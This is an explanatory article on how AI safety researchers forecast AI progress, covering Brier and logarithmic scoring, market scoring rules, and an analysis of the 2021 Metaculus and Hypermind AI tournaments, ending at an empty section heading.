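# Forecasting AI Progress for AI Safety Research: Tournaments, Surveys and Prediction Markets

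## Why AI safety researchers forecast, and how forecasts are scored and priced

Forecasting AI progress means assigning probabilities to measurable developments in artificial intelligence and later checking them against what happened. Investors and governments want these forecasts, as do people who work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm as they grow more capable.

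A typical forecasting question is what the best accuracy on ImageNet will be on 14 January 2022. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with the object in it. Researchers test a program on photographs that were not in its training data, and its top-1 accuracy is the percentage for which its first guess matches the label. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues call ImageNet accuracy "a barometer for progress in computer vision" in *When does dough become a bagel*. The public forecasting website Metaculus put the question to its users about a year before the date, in *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*. The combined forecast of the 48 people who answered was 87 per cent, and the best score on the day was 88.3 per cent.

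A safety researcher could use that 87 to decide what to study. Suppose she builds tools that explain why an image classifier makes its mistakes, and the work will take two years. If the best classifiers gain about a point a year, the mistakes she studies now will still be roughly the ones that matter when she finishes. If they are about to gain five points, most of her examples will be out of date, and she would do better to collect the rare, odd errors that remain in the strongest models. Once the forecast date has passed, she can also compare the result with what she expected and ask what she had wrong about the speed of the field. One number about photographs is not enough to plan a career around, but forecasts become useful when there are dozens of them, on different abilities and over several years.

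### Reasons to forecast

AI safety researchers most often forecast AI progress to judge how long they have before dangerous systems might arrive. A method for controlling AI systems that needs fifteen years of development is worth pursuing if dangerous systems are forty years away, but probably not if they are five years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes "tremendous value in reducing uncertainty regarding timelines of AI progress", for governments and large organisations as much as for researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same need, since companies, universities and governments are already making plans that depend on how they expect AI to develop.

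Forecasts can also help people choose which problems to work on, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues give this as the reason safety researchers in particular are interested in them. A researcher deciding between studying image classifiers and studying programs that write software would like to know which will be powerful and widely used by the time her results appear. When the same team asked a panel of experts what the young field of AI forecasting should study, one of the top priorities was how to make forecasts guide action, which suggests that nobody was sure how to do this in 2020.

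Forecasts can also help researchers see whether safety is keeping pace with capability. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, one of which measured robustness, or how well a model classifies images that have been altered to fool it. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that robustness had improved more slowly than the forecasters expected while the other abilities had improved faster, which he found worrying. The comparison is weak evidence because it includes only one robustness benchmark. It also depends on having forecasts for both safety and capability, since points on a robustness test and points on a mathematics test have no common unit, but progress on each can be measured against what informed people expected.

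The results had surprised Steinhardt, so he also wrote down his own predictions for the following year, then graded them publicly alongside everyone else's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). Writing predictions down lets people test their picture of AI against events, since most people recall having expected roughly what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a larger exercise of this sort, in which the AI Futures Project checked the first year of *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of very fast progress. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, and the real figure was about $20 billion. Its forecast for the length of programming task that AI systems can complete was harder to grade. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the central path of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had circulated, which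 contained an error. The verdict on the scenario therefore depends on which curve counts as the prediction, which is a good argument for fixing predictions in writing, with numbers, at the start.

Funders have their own use for forecasts. The value of safety research funded today depends on what AI systems look like years later, so a foundation that makes many such grants is in effect betting on AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to run an AI tournament with Metaculus, and funded the contract through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It later commissioned many more questions to get more accurate models of where AI was heading. It is much harder to establish whether forecasts have influenced any grant decisions.

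### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question needs a quantity, a date and a written rule for deciding the answer. "Will computer vision get much better soon?" has none of these, so no one can score it. Applying the rule once the date has come is called resolving the question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that forecasting targets must be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. They suspect that early AI forecasts did poorly because they asked about machine intelligence in general, for which no measure existed. They contrast this with chess, where in 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

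Even a question as simple as the ImageNet one must specify exactly which measure it uses and which models count. Some researchers report top-5 accuracy, which credits a model if the right label is among its five best guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, by AI Impacts, quotes a 2015 network with a top-5 error of 4.49 per cent, or an accuracy of 95.5 per cent, well above the 88.3 per cent that settled the top-1 question six years later. Vasudevan and colleagues write of models with more than 90 per cent top-1 accuracy by 2022, which is hard to reconcile with 88.3 per cent in January of that year unless the question excluded some models. Several companion questions on Metaculus counted only models trained on the benchmark's own training images, with no extra data, and a similar restriction would explain the gap. A forecaster who knew the field well but overlooked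 such a rule could have been two percentage points off.

A forecasting question also needs dates. An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020), concerned performance on 14 June 2021. It opened on 14 December 2020, closed to new forecasts on 13 February 2021, and resolved on 15 June. The four months between closing and resolution prevented people from waiting until the answer was known and submitting it as a forecast. Someone must also decide how each question resolves. In its AI tournament, Metaculus kept final discretion over the resolution of every question.

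Precise questions have a drawback that no rule for writing questions removes: the easier a question is to resolve, the more likely it is to concern a test score or a count, and the less closely it tends to relate to what safety researchers worry about.

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single probability. For a question with a numerical answer, the forecaster gives a distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible results, because a single estimate such as "87 per cent" does not show how surprising a result of 88.3 would be. People usually draw the distribution as a curve that is high over the values they think likely. Metaculus' own weighted combination of its users' forecasts put a quarter of the probability below 86.5, half below 86.9 and three quarters below 87.6.

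A reader can use such a curve to find the chance of passing any threshold. On this one, the chance of a result of 88.3 or higher was about 8 per cent. That is more useful to know than the median, and for safety work it is often the only part that matters, because the case to prepare for is the one in which progress is faster than most people expect.

### Calibration and credible intervals

The ImageNet crowd gave an 8 per cent chance to a result that high. Events with an 8 per cent chance do happen, so we cannot tell from one question whether the crowd was wrong. We can, however, test a forecaster's calibration over many questions. If she is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance will happen, and likewise at 20 or 95 per cent.

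For numerical questions, the same idea applies to credible intervals. A 50 per cent credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an even chance of containing the true value. For the crowd above, it ran from 86.5 to 87.6, and the result fell outside it, as should happen half the time. If results fall outside on eight questions out of ten, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If results almost never fall outside, the intervals are too wide and the forecaster is underconfident.

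Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used a finer version of the test. For each question, he calculated the share of the crowd's probability distribution that lay below the actual result. For the ImageNet question, that share is 92 per cent. Over a set of questions, a well-calibrated crowd should produce shares spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Shares clustered near 100 mean that results have repeatedly exceeded the forecasts, and shares clustered near both ends indicate overconfidence. The test can miss errors that offset each other. If results always land in the upper half of the forecasts for one kind of question and in the lower half for another, the pooled shares can look perfectly even, and the errors show up only when the two kinds are analysed separately.

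Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. If fifty of a hundred yes-or-no questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help readers tell which questions will resolve yes. A forecaster who says 90 per cent for half of the questions and 10 per cent for the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and much more informative. Calibration alone can't distinguish the two forecasters, so a score is needed.

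### Scoring rules

The best-known score is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 on every question. One who always says 90 or 10 per cent and is right nine times in ten gets 0.01 on nine questions and 0.81 on the tenth, an average of 0.09.

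Squaring the difference gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening should report 0.7.

- If she reports 0.7, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 when it doesn't. By her own lights she should expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- If she rounds up and reports 1, her penalty is 0 when it happens and 1 when it doesn't, and she should expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

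Reporting 0.7 gives her the lowest expected penalty. In general, if she believes p and reports r, the expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain she is about the event. The other term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

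A simpler rule, which uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome without squaring it, does not reward honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should claim to be certain. An organiser who paid by this rule would collect forecasts of 0 and 1 and learn very little from them.

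Raw Brier scores are hard to read because forecasting 50 per cent on every yes-or-no question earns 0.25, and good forecasters differ in the second decimal place. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, introduced a Brier Index for its public ranking of AI forecasters. The index converts the score to a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

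The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0, for an event forecast with certainty. This rule is also proper. If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −0.61, while reporting 0.99 gives −1.39. Reporting 1 risks a score of minus infinity, because it gives the other outcome a probability of zero. The Brier penalty on a single question is at most 1.

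For numerical questions the logarithmic score uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value. Take two imaginary forecasters on the ImageNet question, both with bell-shaped curves centred on 87. The narrow one has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so she puts about two thirds of her probability between 86.5 and 87.5. The wide one has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Their scores under three possible results are these:

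| Best accuracy on the day | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 87.0 | −0.23 | −1.32 |
| 88.3 | −3.61 | −1.70 |
| 89.0 | −8.23 | −2.21 |

When both are exactly right, the narrow forecaster leads by 1.1, her largest possible lead. At 88.3, the true result, she trails by 1.9, and at 89 she would trail by 6. A bell curve falls very fast several standard deviations from its center, and taking the logarithm makes the loss grow with the square of the miss. Narrow forecasts therefore improve a forecaster's score only if she really is that well informed.

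To make these scores comparable between questions, Prieto compared them with the score of a flat distribution over the question's whole allowed range, which is what somebody with no idea would forecast. If the range is ten points wide, the flat forecast scores −2.30. With the outcome at 88.3, the wide forecaster beats that score and the narrow one does not, although her best guess was only 1.3 points off. The real crowd also scored worse than the flat forecast on this question, by about 1.1. A reader who looked only at the crowd's median would have thought its forecast rather good.

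Some people find this too harsh, since the logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed just beside the true value. A gentler rule, the continuous ranked probability score, treats a numerical question as a series of yes-or-no questions (will the result be below 86? below 86.1?) and adds up the Brier penalties. With a result of 88.3, the narrow forecaster's penalty is 1.02 and the wide one's is 0.77, a far smaller gap than under the logarithmic score. The rule is still proper because it is a sum of proper scores. The choice between the two for AI questions is partly a matter of taste, but the logarithmic score gives more weight to surprises, which are what safety researchers most want forecasters to allow for.

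The way prizes are awarded can also weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Metaculus told entrants to its AI tournament that they should expect the highest score if they reported their true beliefs. It averaged each score over the time a question was open, which rewarded early forecasts and prompt updates, and it gave extra points for beating other users. But it awarded prizes by rank. In the six-month round, first place earned $2,200, fifth place $900 and sixth place nothing. An entrant who expects honest forecasts to put her in tenth place therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating lowers her expected score but widens the spread of her possible scores, which raises her chance of reaching the top five, and she loses no prize money if she drops to fortieth instead. The temptation is modest because luck matters less over the thirty questions in a round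 than it would on one, but only paying in proportion to score removes it.

### How a market price becomes a probability

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell a contract that pays 1 (a dollar, say, or a unit of play money) if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, the event could be that the best ImageNet accuracy on 14 January 2022 is above 88 per cent. The market has no explicit scoring formula.

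Suppose the contract costs 0.60 and a trader believes the chance is 0.70. If she buys, she gains 0.40 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.60 with probability 0.3, for an expected profit of 0.10. Buying pushes the price up, and she has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 0.70 or she has staked as much as she is willing to risk. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.50 likewise expects to profit by selling. The price settles where neither side wants to trade any more, so it can be read as a probability that gives more weight to people with more money or more conviction.

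A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Money held in a contract earns no interest unless the market pays it. If a savings account pays 4 per cent a year, a contract that is certain to pay 1 in two years is worth only about 0.92 today, so traders have no reason to bid it higher. Many questions about AI run for years, so this matters more for them than for an election next week.

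A worse problem for specialist subjects is that hardly anybody trades. A buyer needs a seller, and on a Tuesday afternoon there may be nobody in the world who wants to sell a contract about image classifiers. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised a remedy called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A program stands ready to trade with anyone at any time, at prices that come from a formula. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that the program has sold so far, and b a constant that the organiser chooses. The program keeps track of the quantity

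C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

and charges for each trade the amount by which the trade raises C. The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1.

On a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and nothing sold yet, both prices are 0.50 and C = 100 × ln 2 = 69.3. A trader who buys 50 "yes" contracts raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4 and pays the difference, about 28.1, or 0.56 per contract. Her purchase moves the price of "yes" to about 0.62. If the event happens, she collects 50, for a profit of 21.9; otherwise she loses her 28.1. A larger b makes the price harder to move. With b = 10, the same purchase would have moved it to 0.99.

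As the name suggests, this kind of market works like a scoring rule. Suppose our trader believes the probability is 0.70 and buys until the price reaches it. She pays 51.1 for about 85 contracts. If the event happens, her profit is 33.6, which is 100 × (ln 0.70 − ln 0.50). If it doesn't, she loses the 51.1 she paid, which is 100 × (ln 0.50 − ln 0.30). In both cases, she receives b times the difference between the logarithmic score of her own forecast and that of the price she found. Each trader is therefore paid for improving on the forecast before hers.

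The organiser funds the improvement and may regard the loss as the price of the information. On a question with n possible outcomes, the organiser can lose at most b ln n, which is 69.3 here. For a numerical question, the organiser can divide the range into bands and sell a contract on each, and the prices together form a rough probability distribution. With five bands and b = 100, the organiser would risk at most 161.

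### Markets, tournaments and surveys

In a forecasting tournament, people submit probabilities or distributions directly instead of trading. Each participant gets an individual score, and the organisers combine the submissions into a crowd forecast, often by taking the median. An expert survey is simpler. Researchers send a questionnaire to people who know the field and summarise the replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list tournaments, surveys and prediction markets among the methods that rely on human judgement, as opposed to statistical methods such as extrapolating chess ratings.

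| | Prediction market | Forecasting tournament | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a participant does | Buys and sells contracts | Submits probabilities and revises them | Fills in a questionnaire, usually once |
| What accuracy earns | Trading profit | Points, prizes or pay under a scoring rule | As a rule, nothing |
| Where the crowd forecast comes from | The latest price | A median or weighted average | A median or average of the replies |
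| Typical trouble | Few traders, and money tied up for years | Prizes by rank, and forecasts that go stale | Loose wording, and no cost for a careless answer |

Surveys are loose, but they remain in use because they reach people who would never enter a forecasting contest and can ask about events too distant or too vague to settle a bet on. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one that asked AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as AI providing phone banking services as well as a human does. The researchers could be asked for the years by which a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, or for its chance of arriving by fixed years, such as 2026 and 2036. Both kinds of answer give points on the same curve, which shows how the probability rises over time. Grading the answers requires deciding which milestones AI has reached. The article's writer tried this and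 found it hard and subjective, since nobody had written a rule for deciding when a milestone like phone banking had been met.

Organisers also combine these methods. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of each other's answers and answer again, so they can respond to each other's views a little as traders in a market do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study to draw up their research agenda.

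Hypermind became known for prediction markets, but its AI contests were tournaments in the table's terms, so the numbers they produced are not market prices. Entrants submitted probability distributions, did not trade with each other, and earned money according to a scoring rule. Steinhardt, who hired professional forecasters through the platform, says their pay typically follows a proper scoring rule that rewards calibration.

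## The 2021 tournaments on Metaculus and Hypermind: ImageNet, computing power and business indicators

Around the beginning of 2021, separate crowds on Hypermind and Metaculus forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy. The questions ran in parallel on the two platforms and covered benchmark scores, supercomputers, research papers and the performance of technology companies.

### Hypermind

Hypermind began in 2000 as NewsFutures, a prediction market that Emile Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick built in Annapolis, Maryland, after reading an article by Robin Hanson. According to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, the market opened first in France, ran as a sports exchange on *USA Today*'s website, and then attracted corporate clients such as the drug maker Eli Lilly. In 2012 the company joined the Good Judgment Project, a study of geopolitical forecasting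 funded by an American intelligence research agency, and in 2014 it launched the Hypermind market.

Traders on that market use play money. Everyone starts with the same amount and nobody is given more, so people who trade badly lose their influence on prices. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their play-money profits. Hypermind also uses the market to recruit for its panel of several hundred proven forecasters, whose predictions it sells to companies and governments.

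*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets that resolved between 2014 and 2026. The two-outcome markets had an average Brier score of about 0.125, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. Hypermind assessed its own accuracy, but the data are public and the margin is large. The study provides little evidence about forecasts of AI, because 70 per cent of the markets concerned elections and geopolitics and only 4 per cent concerned science, technology or health.

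Servan-Schreiber's confidence in crowds rests partly on a result called the diversity theorem, which he described in ActuIA's *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, an interview about the 2021 contest. If the crowd forecast is the mean of the individual forecasts, then

(crowd's error)² = average of the individual squared errors − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

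Suppose three people forecast an ImageNet score of 86, 87 and 88, and the result is 88.3. Their squared errors average 2.36, and the spread around their mean of 87, which is the crowd's forecast, is 0.67. The crowd's squared error is the difference, 1.69, so the crowd does better than its average member. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the crowd more accurate. If the three had said 84, 87 and 90, the average squared error would be 7.69, the spread would be 6, and the crowd's squared error would still be 1.69. The theorem therefore doesn't support Servan-Schreiber's further claim that the more experts diverge on a complex subject, the more likely the crowd is to be the most reliable forecaster. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares.

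### Metaculus

Metaculus users submit forecasts without trading, and can revise them until a question closes. The site's community forecast is roughly the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Metaculus also computes a "Metaculus prediction" with a private formula that gives more weight to users with good track records.

Giving proven forecasters extra weight has not always improved Metaculus's AI forecasts. In 2023, Metaculus scored all 152 of its resolved AI questions. The weighted forecast did better than the community forecast on the 64 yes-or-no questions, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207, but slightly worse on the 88 numerical questions, with a continuous ranked probability score of 0.103 against 0.096. Lower is better on both scores.

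Awarding prizes by rank tempts entrants to exaggerate their forecasts and discourages them from sharing information. An entrant who finds an obscure paper with a record score can improve her own forecast, but posting it in the comments improves everyone else's too and gains her nothing in the ranking. Metaculus offset this a little by reserving part of its prize money for essays. It is hard to tell how much information entrants withheld. Nobody commented on one object-detection question that the crowd got badly wrong, but users worked out in the comments which models counted for a language-modelling question with a confusing rule.

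### The contract, the questions and the prizes

Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) dates the $121,124 contract to March 2021 and lists four themes: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact.

Hypermind's contest ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021 and had 26 questions. Anyone could enter for free, and the best forecasters shared about $7,000, as ActuIA reported in *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Some questions were about 2023 and others about 2030.

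The Metaculus tournament started on 9 December 2020, ended on 1 May 2023 and offered $50,000. Metaculus said that it wanted a large collection of AI forecasts over different periods, which it could use to train better ways of combining forecasts. Its advisory board included researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The top five entrants in each category won money:

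| Prize | What it rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 30 short-term questions, such as benchmark scores in June 2021 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | About 30 medium-term questions, such as scores in January 2022 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | About 30 long-term questions, such as scores in February 2023 | $7,500 |
| Bayes | Best results over all three rounds | $20,000 |
| Dreyfus | Essays analysing AI progress | $6,500 |

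Metaculus lists 90 questions for the tournament across the three rounds. Prieto, who analysed the forecasts for Open Philanthropy, counts 111 and doesn't explain the other 21. Some of them were probably questions with much later dates. In December 2020 Metaculus also opened questions about the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, which were too late for a tournament that ended in 2023 to pay prizes for. Metaculus and Prieto may also have counted questions with several dates differently.

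By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. If all 90 tournament questions were due by then, at least 21 of them had no clear answer, which is a lot for questions written to be easy to settle.

### The ImageNet forecasts

The standard ImageNet benchmark has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for testing, each with one correct label out of 1,000. A program that guessed at random would have a top-1 accuracy of 0.1 per cent. Metaculus asked for the best accuracy on four dates:

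| Date | Crowd's median | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2021 | 86.6% | 86.78% |
| 14 January 2022 | 87% | 88.3% |
| 14 December 2024 | 91.9% | No result posted by November 2025 |
| 14 December 2026 | 93.6% | Not yet due |

For June 2021, the median forecast was very accurate, but the spread was too narrow. The weighted forecast put half its probability between 86.46 and 86.64. The score used to resolve the question matches an entry in OpenCodePapers' *Image classification on ImageNet*, a ranking of published results, for a paper dated 27 May 2021, three months after forecasting had closed.

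The same ranking helps to explain the larger miss in January 2022. It lists an entry from June 2021 at 87.1 per cent, one from 11 November at 87.8, and one from 24 November at 88.3. Both November papers hid parts of each photograph and trained a network to reconstruct them before teaching it the labels. Forecasters could not reasonably have predicted those particular papers in early 2021, but new training methods do appear in this field, and forecasters can allow for them by putting more probability on high scores.

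The ranking also supports the suspicion that these two questions excluded models trained on extra data. By June 2021 a model trained on extra photographs had already reached 90.2 per cent, so without such a rule the answer that month would have been at least that high.

The long-range forecasts now look too high, but this is still uncertain because Metaculus' *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020) is not due to resolve until 13 December 2026. CoCa, a Google model from May 2022, scored 91.0 per cent, and Codesota's *ImageNet-1k*, a ranking updated in May 2026, still gives 91 as the top of the range. OmniVec's developers claimed 92.4 per cent in 2023, which would exceed the crowd's median for 2024. That claim warrants caution, since OpenCodePapers lists the successor model, OmniVec2, at only 89.3.

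If 91.0 stands, the best model must eliminate more than a quarter of its remaining errors to reach 93.6. Codesota attributes a meaningful share of those errors to photographs whose official label is debatable, and better vision can't fix those. If the long-range questions also exclude extra training data, the relevant record is closer to 88 than to 91, so the crowd was further off.

Metaculus also built an index, a single number meant to track image classification as a whole. Each question defined the formula, which existed only for the tournament. In Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021), the crowd forecast 124 for January 2022 and the result was 121.13. The forecasts in the other rounds were similarly close, at 116 for June 2021 (result 118.29) and 131 for February 2023 (result 128.94).

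The index results are somewhat uncertain because two sources give different figures. Prieto's data give 120.87 for June 2021 and 123.71 for January 2022, both exactly 2.58 higher than the results Metaculus now displays. Since the gap is the same on both dates, it probably reflects a later correction to one component of the formula. The crowd's forecast for January 2022 was almost exactly right if the result was 123.71, but too optimistic if it was 121.13.

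The Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the index in December 2026 is 204, with a 50% chance that it falls between 176 and 247. If the index kept its pace from mid-2021 to early 2023, it would reach about 150 by then. As with ImageNet, forecasters who had underestimated progress over the next six months seem to have overestimated it over the next six years.

### The loss of Papers with Code

Someone has to find the best published score before a benchmark question can resolve. For years, people usually looked on Papers with Code, a free website that linked papers to their code and ranked their results. Byerly and colleagues describe it as the best-known record of the leading methods in deep learning. It had more than 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*.

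Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the leaderboards are gone, as Codesota reports in *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). Codesota is one of several would-be successors, so it has an interest in describing the gap as large. The old data remain public, so Metaculus could still use them to settle a question about December 2024, but not one about December 2026.

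The site is hard to replace. In *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy tested programs that read ImageNet papers and extract the top-1 accuracy. The programs had trouble when a paper was vague about which dataset was used, gave its score only in a table, or left out top-1 accuracy. In 2026 nielz_r, an engineer at Hugging Face, described using AI agents to rebuild the leaderboards while checking the results himself. He had then covered only prominent papers that he already knew held records. That approach would work for a famous benchmark, but could easily miss an obscure paper that narrowly beats an old record.

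The records were imperfect even while Papers with Code was running. Prieto could not reconcile the scores on the site with the official result of a question about labelling every pixel in street scenes. For another question, the site's table included language models that the rules excluded, so forecasters who trusted the table would have started from the wrong number.

### Did the crowd underestimate AI?

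Prieto found no overall bias in the crowd's forecasts on the 69 resolved Metaculus questions. Results fell above and below the crowd's median about as often as expected, but only because errors on different topics cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It was also slightly too optimistic about business indicators, though that could have been chance.

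Prieto considers but doubts the explanation that AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lagged behind. Some of the other measures have little to do with AI, and nearly all the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the explanation were right, it would worry safety researchers, because capable systems would arrive before most people had noticed.

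Thirty-two of the 69 questions concerned benchmarks. The crowd underestimated progress on these, but that result depends heavily on the date. The table gives the average share of the crowd's distribution that lay below the actual result, with faster progress counted as higher. An unbiased crowd should average about 50 per cent.

| Date of the result | Benchmark questions | Average share below the result |
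|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 77% |
| January 2022 | 10 | 65% |
| February 2023 | 11 | 47% |

The crowd was too pessimistic over a few months and roughly unbiased over two years. The early misses probably happened because forecasters watched a record stand for weeks and concluded that it would last. For the best object-detection score in June 2021, they put half their probability between 57.3 and 57.6. A paper published about a month after the question closed raised the record, and the final result was 58.7. Prieto looked at the trend over several years and saw nothing unusual in the jump. On a question about language modelling, the weighted forecast had a narrower peak at the existing record than the community forecast, which suggests that the users with the best track records were especially sure the record would stand.

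Over two years, forecasts could also be too high, because researchers lose interest in some benchmarks and the records stop improving. The crowd expected the best score on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, to rise to 91.6 by February 2023, but it was still 87.8, the same as in June 2021. Several of the later questions also counted only models trained without extra data, while leading laboratories were training on more and more of it. This explanation is only plausible, because there were so few questions and the same dozen or so benchmarks kept recurring. Still, it suggests that "crowds underestimate progress on benchmarks" is too simple a lesson for future forecasts.

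### How well did the crowd do?

On Prieto's scale, a flat distribution scores zero, and the crowd averaged 0.701. The scale is logarithmic, so the crowd typically gave the true value about twice the probability density that a flat distribution would. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, which corresponds to nearly nine times the flat distribution's density. Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance despite the prize money, and suggested that the questions were unusually hard or had attracted less careful forecasting.

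In the discussion below Prieto's article, a Metaculus employee objected that comparing scores at closing time was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on the site. He also disputed the significance of the finding that 70 per cent of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast only two times in three, because the unlikely totals sometimes come up. Both objections are right, and the second is a useful warning for anyone reading a table of forecasting scores. But neither explains why AI questions scored worse than others in Metaculus' own, broader analysis.

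The average also depends heavily on a few questions. Two questions about graphics cards scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average would have been 0.93. Four other questions account for half of the total. In two of those, the record had not changed, and the crowd had predicted this with great precision. The other two were about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and their result was exactly the lowest value the question allowed, which inflated the score.

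Scores were not clearly lower on questions with longer horizons, and they were not higher on questions with more forecasters. Every question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, so the second result shows only that adding people within that range helped little. Who takes part may matter more than how many do. In an earlier set of Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts had an average score of 1.766, though on just 11 numerical questions.

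### Computing power

It makes sense for safety researchers to forecast computing power, because developers have made much of their progress by training larger models for longer. Ten of the resolved questions were in this category, but only two of them were about training AI systems.

Six questions relied on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. It ranks machines by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations using high-precision arithmetic. Owners submit their own results, so a company can leave its AI cluster off the list. Prieto points out that most of the listed machines run numerical simulations, such as weather models, and that some of the leading ones had no graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. The crowd forecast a combined speed of 3.95 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of calculations per second)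 for November 2021, and the listed total was 3.04. Chinese operators were probably under-reporting their machines by then. For these reasons, a safety researcher would learn very little about AI from the crowd's error.

The questions about graphics cards asked how many points of performance on a 3D graphics test a dollar would buy. For January 2022 the crowd forecast 68.8 points per dollar, and the actual figure was 23.2. Prieto attributes the low figure to a rise in prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

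In the two relevant questions, forecasters estimated the most computing power anyone had used to train an AI system, measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.

| Date | Crowd's median | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 16,229 | 8,407 to 31,621 | 13,542 |
| February 2023 | 57,278 | 26,933 to 116,672 | 31,713 |

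Both results were below the crowd's median but well inside the middle half of its forecast distribution, so its forecasts were fairly good. The second result may be too low, because OpenAI released GPT-4 one month after that date and did not disclose how much computing power it had used. Questions about the largest training run get harder to resolve as developers publish less, and leaderboards can't supply the missing information.

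### Business indicators

The crowd was very accurate on business questions a few months ahead. It expected technology and communications companies to make up 39.20 per cent of the S&P 500 in June 2021, and the actual figure was 39.16. It forecast 199.8 for an official index of American semiconductor production, and the result was 198.8.

The two-year forecasts of share prices were far too high. The crowd expected a fund of American technology shares to cost about $460 in February 2023, in 2019 dollars, and it cost $281. It expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.84 trillion, about a quarter more than when the question closed in April 2021. These two misses are much of the reason the crowd looks optimistic about the economic effects of AI, but both were caused by the 2022 slump in technology shares, which had more to do with the stock market than with AI. Share prices were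 also a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy at the time, since Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising.

### The missing half of the experiment

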